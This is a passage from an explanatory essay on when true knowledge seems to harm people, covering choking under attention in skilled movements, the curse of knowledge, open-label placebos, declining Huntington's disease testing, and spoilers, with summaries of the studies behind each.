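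Sometimes a hopeful belief is accurate because holding it changes the outcome. Suppose a student has a 70 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 30 per cent chance if she doesn't, and she studies only if she expects to pass. Either forecast is accurate if she believes it, so she can adopt the hopeful one without believing anything false. This works only if expectations have a large effect on the result. In the first online mathematics test, a gap of 22 percentage points in what people expected led to a gap of about 1 point in their scores, so most of the extra hope was mistaken.

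The LessWrong writer's forecasts may have been partly self-fulfilling in this way. They were based on a record of missed goals, and the discouragement they caused led to more missed goals. The writer recovered with the help of a book about motivation, and still considers forecasting from past results very useful.

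## People whose true knowledge gets in their way

The truth can seem to hold people back in other ways besides discouraging them. Experienced athletes do worse when they think about movements they know well, and experts can be bad at explaining things to beginners. Doctors have long worried that an honest label would stop a placebo from working. People also turn down medical tests and avoid hearing how a film ends.

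### Thinking about a practised movement

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) asked 21 experienced golfers to putt a ball so that it stopped on a square of tape less than two metres away. For one set of 20 putts, the golfers attended to their swing and said "stop" when the club stopped. For another set, they listened to recorded tones and said "tone" when they heard a particular one. The ball stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when they attended to their swing, 13.7 cm when they listened to the tones, and 15.1 cm in ordinary practice.

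The usual explanation is that beginners work through a movement one step at a time, and practice joins the steps into a routine that needs little attention. In 1992 the psychologist R. S. W. Masters proposed that attending to the routine breaks it up again. Each step then has to start separately, which slows the movement and adds a chance of error at every join. If a swing had four joins and each went wrong 3 per cent of the time, about 11 per cent of swings would contain an error that the unbroken routine couldn't produce.

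If this explanation is right, attention should help people who haven't yet formed a routine. Beilock and colleagues tested this with ten experienced footballers and ten novices, all right-footed, who dribbled a ball around six cones. In one condition, the players kept track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. In the other, they listened for a particular word. The table shows their average times in seconds.

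| Players and foot | Ordinary practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the foot slowed the experienced players only when they dribbled with their better foot. With the left foot, they were 1.2 seconds faster when attending to it than when listening for a word. This is good evidence that attention, rather than knowledge, caused the slowdown, because the same players knew just as much about dribbling in every condition. It also counts against the idea that reporting on one's foot is simply more disruptive than listening for words.

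The groups were small, and each player made only two runs per condition with each foot. The practice runs came first, so warming up may explain some of the later improvement. The comparison between the two attention tasks avoids this problem because their order varied from player to player.

Scientific American describes another of Beilock's experiments, which varied how long golfers took to putt. Novices putted worse when they hurried, while experts putted worse when they took their time. Taking longer gives experts more time to think about the swing, though the experiment didn't control what the golfers thought about.

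Knowledge could still play a part, since someone who never learned the steps of a movement as rules can't go back to following them. *The Movement Kinematics and Learning Strategies Associated with Adopting Different Foci* cites Masters and others for the finding that people cope better with pressure if they learned a skill with their attention directed away from their movements. An experiment Beilock and Carr published in 2001 doesn't fit this finding easily. They taught 54 people to putt. One group trained normally, another while repeating certain words from a recording, and a third in front of a video camera. According to Discover's *Why we crack under pressure*, only the third group did as well in a test as in practice.

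The group with the recording had less attention to spare for its movements, but this didn't protect it. The group with the camera had presumably learned as much about putting as the others, and had also got used to feeling self-conscious. If so, a golfer can keep the knowledge and avoid the harm by practising while being watched.

Some psychologists think experts fail under pressure because they're distracted by worry, rather than because they attend to the steps of the task. The Brains Blog's *Choking Under Pressure* describes this theory, in which worries about failing and being judged leave people too little attention for the task. *Facing the fear*, a 2024 review of pressure training for musicians, notes that researchers have increasingly proposed and studied such theories over the past decade. The source of the pressure may matter. *Pressure in the spotlight* (2026) describes how being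 watched can turn people's attention towards the steps of an automatic task, whereas a large prize might make them worry about losing it. In both cases the problem is where people direct their attention, and a golfer who knew less about golf wouldn't worry less about the prize.

### Forgetting what others don't know

In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber described the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when predicting the judgements of people who don't know it. In their experiments, some people learned companies' actual earnings and then predicted the forecasts of others who had not seen them. The informed people's predictions were biased towards the actual earnings, even though this lost them money. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

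A year later Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and estimate how often a listener would recognise them. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but the listeners named 3 out of 120. Tappers hear the tune in their heads while they tap, so they find it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

A teacher can make the same mistake by leaving out a step that seems obvious. In a negotiation, the mistake can cost money. Suppose a woman is selling a guitar that she knows is a rare model. A buyer who recognised it would pay up to $1,000, and a buyer who didn't would pay up to $600. She won't take less than $400. She assumes the buyer recognises the guitar and asks for $900, but he doesn't recognise it and won't pay that much, so she doesn't sell it. If she had thought it was an ordinary guitar, she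 might have asked for $550 and sold it for $150 more than her minimum.

Her knowledge of the guitar seems to have cost her $150, but she also wrongly believes that the buyer recognises the model. If she knew that he didn't, she could ask for $550 as well. Or she could show him proof of what it is, sell it for $900 and gain $500. Learning one more truth would therefore leave her much better off than if she had known nothing about the guitar.

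*Lifting the curse of knowing* reports an experiment that supports this diagnosis. Participants read what a speaker said to someone else and judged whether the listener would think it was sarcastic. Those with private information suggesting sarcasm tended to assume the listener would notice it too. This bias disappeared after participants saw how listeners had taken the speaker's words, but not when they learned only how accurate their own judgements had been. Hearing a student explain the lesson back might therefore help a teacher more than a general warning that students often misunderstand.

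But a missing truth doesn't explain every case. Psychologists also study the curse of knowledge with false-belief tasks, in which a character puts something away and someone else moves it while she is out. Participants have to say where she will look for it. They know she didn't see the move, so they already have the further truth they need. An earlier study found that adults were still biased towards the new location when it was a plausible place for her to look.

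Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated this in seven experiments with large samples. They found an effect in the same direction but estimated it to be less than half as big as in the original study. The original study would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Knowing something that another person has missed therefore seems to make adults' predictions about that person only slightly worse.

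The effect is much clearer in small children. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* describes an experiment in which experimenters asked children aged two and a half where a girl called Emma would look for her apple. The children correctly pointed to the bowl where she had left it. When the experimenters told children where the apple was now, they tended to wrongly point there instead, perhaps because they couldn't yet hold back the first answer that came to mind.

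### Pills that patients know are inert

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill. Doctors have widely assumed that patients feel better after taking one only if they think it might be real medicine. If that were right, patients who learned the truth about the pill would no longer benefit from it.

In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010) tested this with 80 people who had irritable bowel syndrome, a long-term condition that causes abdominal pain. They gave 37 patients a bottle labelled "placebo pills" and gave the other 43 the same amount of attention but no pills. A doctor or nurse had told all the patients that the pills contained no medicine, that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond to pills automatically, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is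 essential. After three weeks, 59 per cent of those with pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of those without.

Most of the patients seem to have believed the label. Of the 29 who answered a question about what was in the pills, 22 wrote "nothing" or named something inert, such as sugar or flour. But the researchers had advertised for people interested in a "mind-body" study, so the patients may have been unusually willing to think such a treatment could work.

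The trial shows that open placebos can do better than nothing. Measuring how much benefit patients lose, if any, by knowing the truth also requires a comparison with concealed placebos. ACRP's *Open label honest placebos may work as well as double blind placebos* (2021) reports a later trial that made this comparison for the same condition. Patients who knew they were taking a placebo improved more than those who took no pill, and the trial found no difference between open placebos and placebos in a double-blind test, where neither patients nor staff know who is getting the drug. However, patients in a double-blind test know that they might be getting a placebo, so the trial didn't compare patients who knew the truth with patients who were sure they were getting the drug.

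Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (2025). On average, open-label placebos improved results by 0.35 standard deviations. The table shows how the effect varied.

| Type of comparison | Number of comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| People with a diagnosed condition | 24 | 0.47 |
| People without one | 39 | 0.29 |
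| What participants reported | 55 | 0.39 |
| Objective measurements | 17 | 0.09 |
| Pills with an encouraging explanation | 55 | 0.38 |
| Pills without one | 8 | 0.11 |

The effect on objective measurements was small enough to be due to chance, and so was the effect of pills given without an encouraging explanation. Earlier reviews found effects of 0.72 and 0.88 in patients, so the estimate has shrunk as researchers have run more trials.

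The biggest problem with these trials is that participants inevitably know which group they are in. Someone who has taken pills for three weeks may report feeling better out of politeness, and someone who got nothing may feel let down. If Fendel and colleagues had applied the standard checklist for bias strictly, every trial would have counted as high-risk. They relaxed one rule and still rated only two of the 60 trials as low-risk.

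Disappointment among untreated patients probably isn't the whole explanation. In Kaptchuk's trial, 29 of the 38 untreated patients who answered the question said they weren't disappointed. In seven of Fendel and colleagues' comparisons, the control group received the same inert treatment, with a technical explanation that didn't lead them to expect any benefit. The average effect in those comparisons was 0.50, so open placebos also did well against controls who had been given something. But people who expect relief may still be quicker to report it.

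Patients can report improvement without a matching change in their symptoms. *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which about half of 120 migraine patients took open placebos for three months on top of their usual care. The placebos made no significant difference to the number of days with headaches, but 47 per cent of the patients who took them said they had improved, compared with 24 per cent of the others. Those who took them also reported less disability from pain. This could be a real benefit, if patients coped better with the same number of headaches, or it could be a change in how they answered questions.

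Concealed placebos can have the same limitation. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes an experiment with 46 asthma patients. A measure of lung function improved by 20.1 per cent with a real drug, and by 7.5 per cent with either a placebo inhaler or no treatment. Yet patients reported 45 per cent relief with the placebo, compared with 50 per cent with the drug and 21 per cent with no treatment. Because the placebo improved lung function no more than no treatment did, learning the truth about the inhaler couldn't have taken away any benefit to lung function.

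But belief does sometimes act on the body. Concealed placebos for pain can make the body release its own opioids. Fendel and colleagues knew of only one experiment showing a biological mechanism for pain relief from open placebos, so it is less clear that open placebos have the same physical effects.

The expectation of relief seems to be the belief that matters. *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings* (2026) describes a study of people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Their pain fell over time when they took pills they knew were placebos with encouraging instructions, and rose when the instructions were neutral. A patient can correctly believe both that a pill contains no medicine and that taking it may help her feel better. Her expectation of relief may help bring that relief about, as the student's confidence helps her succeed by leading her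 to study.

If a doctor told patients more about the evidence than Kaptchuk's patients heard, including that the average benefit is modest and that objective measurements hardly change, some might expect less and feel less relief. A true belief would then reduce the effect, but it would be a belief about how well placebos work rather than about what is in the pill.

### Declining a test for Huntington's disease

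Huntington's disease gradually damages a person's movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, death follows about 20 years later, and there is no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether someone has the mutation, and everyone who has it will develop the disease if they live long enough.

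Most people at risk choose not to take the test. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who hadn't taken it. Over ten years, about 7 per cent did, and only about 5 per cent did so before they had symptoms. *It's being part of the big picture* gives a higher estimate of 15 to 26 per cent for people at risk in general.

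The test result would be useful to them. People who knew they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, and much more likely to make major changes to their finances. People who hadn't taken the test lived almost exactly like those who knew they were free of it. This was true even of people whose symptoms put their risk above 90 per cent, although there was some sign that they retired earlier. So some of them were planning for a long, healthy life that they probably wouldn't have.

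Their beliefs were also far too hopeful. At each visit, an examiner checked participants for signs of the disease but didn't tell them the results. Those with unmistakable signs put their own risk at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them said they had no chance of having the mutation.

Few people took the test, and 60 per cent of participants said they preferred to live with uncertainty. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, but only 20 per cent called the expense an important reason for not taking the test, so cost doesn't explain why so few took it.

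Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a good future. A person first decides whether to take the test. If she doesn't, she can believe whatever she likes about her health, but she has to act on that belief. Later she finds out the truth. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to her.

| | She acts as if healthy | She acts as if sick |
|---|---|---|
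| She is healthy | 1 | 1 − Φ |
| She is sick | −Ω | 0 |

Φ and Ω are the losses from planning for the wrong future. Let p be her real risk, C the cost of the test, and δ the weight she gives to anticipation. If she doesn't take the test and persuades herself that she is healthy, she enjoys the full anticipation of a healthy life but may plan badly:

Without the test: δ + (1 − p) − pΩ

With the test: δ(1 − p) + (1 − p) − C

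Subtracting the first line from the second gives the value of taking the test:

p(Ω − δ) − C

If she is sick, the test saves her the loss from bad planning, Ω, but takes away her pleasant anticipation, δ. If she is healthy, it changes neither. If δ is larger than Ω, she will refuse the test even when it is free.

The formula applies as long as she would otherwise act as if she were healthy. With both losses set at 0.5, the model gives these values for the test before subtracting its cost:

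| Weight on anticipation | Value at 50% risk | Value at 70% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Suppose taking the test carries a penalty of 0.12. Someone who gives no weight to anticipation takes it whether their risk is 50 or 70 per cent. Someone who gives anticipation a weight of 0.3 declines at 50 per cent but accepts at 70 per cent, because false hope is then more likely to lead to bad plans. This matches the finding that people became more likely to take the test as they developed more signs of the disease.

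The model also fits the behaviour of people who have already accepted that they are ill. About 30 per cent of those with acknowledged symptoms had taken the test, and in another study, 75 per cent of those who noticed symptoms had. They had no hope left to protect, and may have needed proof of the disease for a disability claim.

An ordinary model without anticipation wouldn't explain the hopeful beliefs. It could explain why people act as if they were healthy, but only if preparing for an illness that never comes were at least nine times as bad as failing to prepare for one that does. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire or have children too early or too late, and the answers were fairly evenly split. This is only weak evidence against such a large difference, because they didn't ask how much worse one mistake would be than the other. A similar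 model of wishful thinking fits most of the facts about as well, so the data don't show exactly how people come to hold these beliefs.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the test harmful in this model. Suppose a woman with a 50 per cent risk accepts that figure, acts as if she is healthy and gives anticipation a weight of 0.6. Her anticipation is worth 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.15. Taking the test raises this to an average of 0.30, because her anticipation will be worth 0.6 after good news and nothing after bad news. She gains even before she uses the result to plan. If she has instead persuaded herself that she is healthy, her anticipation is already worth the full 0.6, and the test halves it on average because it may take away a false belief that she enjoys.

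The truth would still help the second woman plan her life. She refuses it because she also wants to feel hopeful, and in the model refusing makes her better off overall. Real people may weigh hope against planning wrongly, especially if they underestimate how much the truth would change their plans. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) adds that some people decline because they worry about the effect on their children, a reason the model leaves out.

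### Do spoilers spoil stories?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives the example of people who avoid learning how a film ends. These people expect to enjoy the film less if they know the ending, but they could be wrong, so an experiment is still needed to test whether they would.

In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) gave 819 people short stories to read, some with an opening paragraph that gave away the ending. The table shows the average enjoyment ratings.

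| Type of story | With spoiler | Without spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 6.20 | 5.79 |
| Mystery | 7.29 | 6.60 |
| Literary | 5.50 | 5.03 |

Readers enjoyed all three types of story slightly more when they knew the ending. OnFiction (2011), a blog about the psychology of fiction, points out that this happened only when the spoiler was separate from the story. The spoiler had no effect when the researchers made it part of the opening.

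One explanation is that knowing the ending makes a story easier to follow. The Conversation's *Enough with the spoiler alerts* reports that when the researchers tested this with stories that were already easy to follow, spoilers made no difference to how much students enjoyed them. This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

Two later studies, by Johnson and Rosenbaum and by Levine, Betzner and Autry, failed to find that spoilers increase enjoyment. Johnson and Rosenbaum also found that people who don't much enjoy thinking hard tended to prefer spoiled stories, while people who seek strong emotions enjoyed unspoiled ones more. Autry cautioned that participants had no earlier interest in the stories. A spoiler may reduce enjoyment much more for someone who has waited years for the next *Star Wars* film than for someone reading an unfamiliar story for a psychologist.

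These experiments weaken the claim that spoilers usually reduce enjoyment, but a reader can want more than enjoyment. If she wants to work out for herself who the murderer is, she can't do so after someone has told her, however much she likes the book. The crime novel counterexample to Good's theorem likewise requires only one reader who wants suspense, so an average over 819 people can't refute it.

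### Different causes of harm

A useful test is whether someone could keep the true belief and avoid the harm. The table applies it to each case.

| Case | Cause of the harm | Could the person keep the knowledge and avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Practised movement | Misdirected attention | Yes, by attending to something else or practising under observation |
| Teaching and bargaining | Usually a missing truth about what others know | Usually, by finding out what they know |
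| Placebo | Loss of an expectation that affects how the patient feels | Often, if she has an honest reason to expect relief |
| Huntington's test | Loss of a hopeful belief that the person enjoys | Only partly, since better plans may not make up for the lost hope |
| Spoilers | Not knowing is part of what the reader wants | No, if she wants to be surprised |

The golfer and the guitar seller have knowledge that is useful for their goals, but they lose out for other reasons. The placebo and the Huntington's test are different because a belief can affect how people feel without first changing what they do. Good's theorem leaves out such effects because it covers only the value that information has for improving choices. A patient who learns that her pill is a placebo can still expect to feel better, but a woman who learns that she has the Huntington's mutation can't go on believing that she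 is healthy.

Of these people, only the reader who wants to be surprised needs to stay ignorant whatever the truth is. Knowing any ending in advance would spoil the surprise, whereas the woman who fears Huntington's disease would be pleased to get good news.
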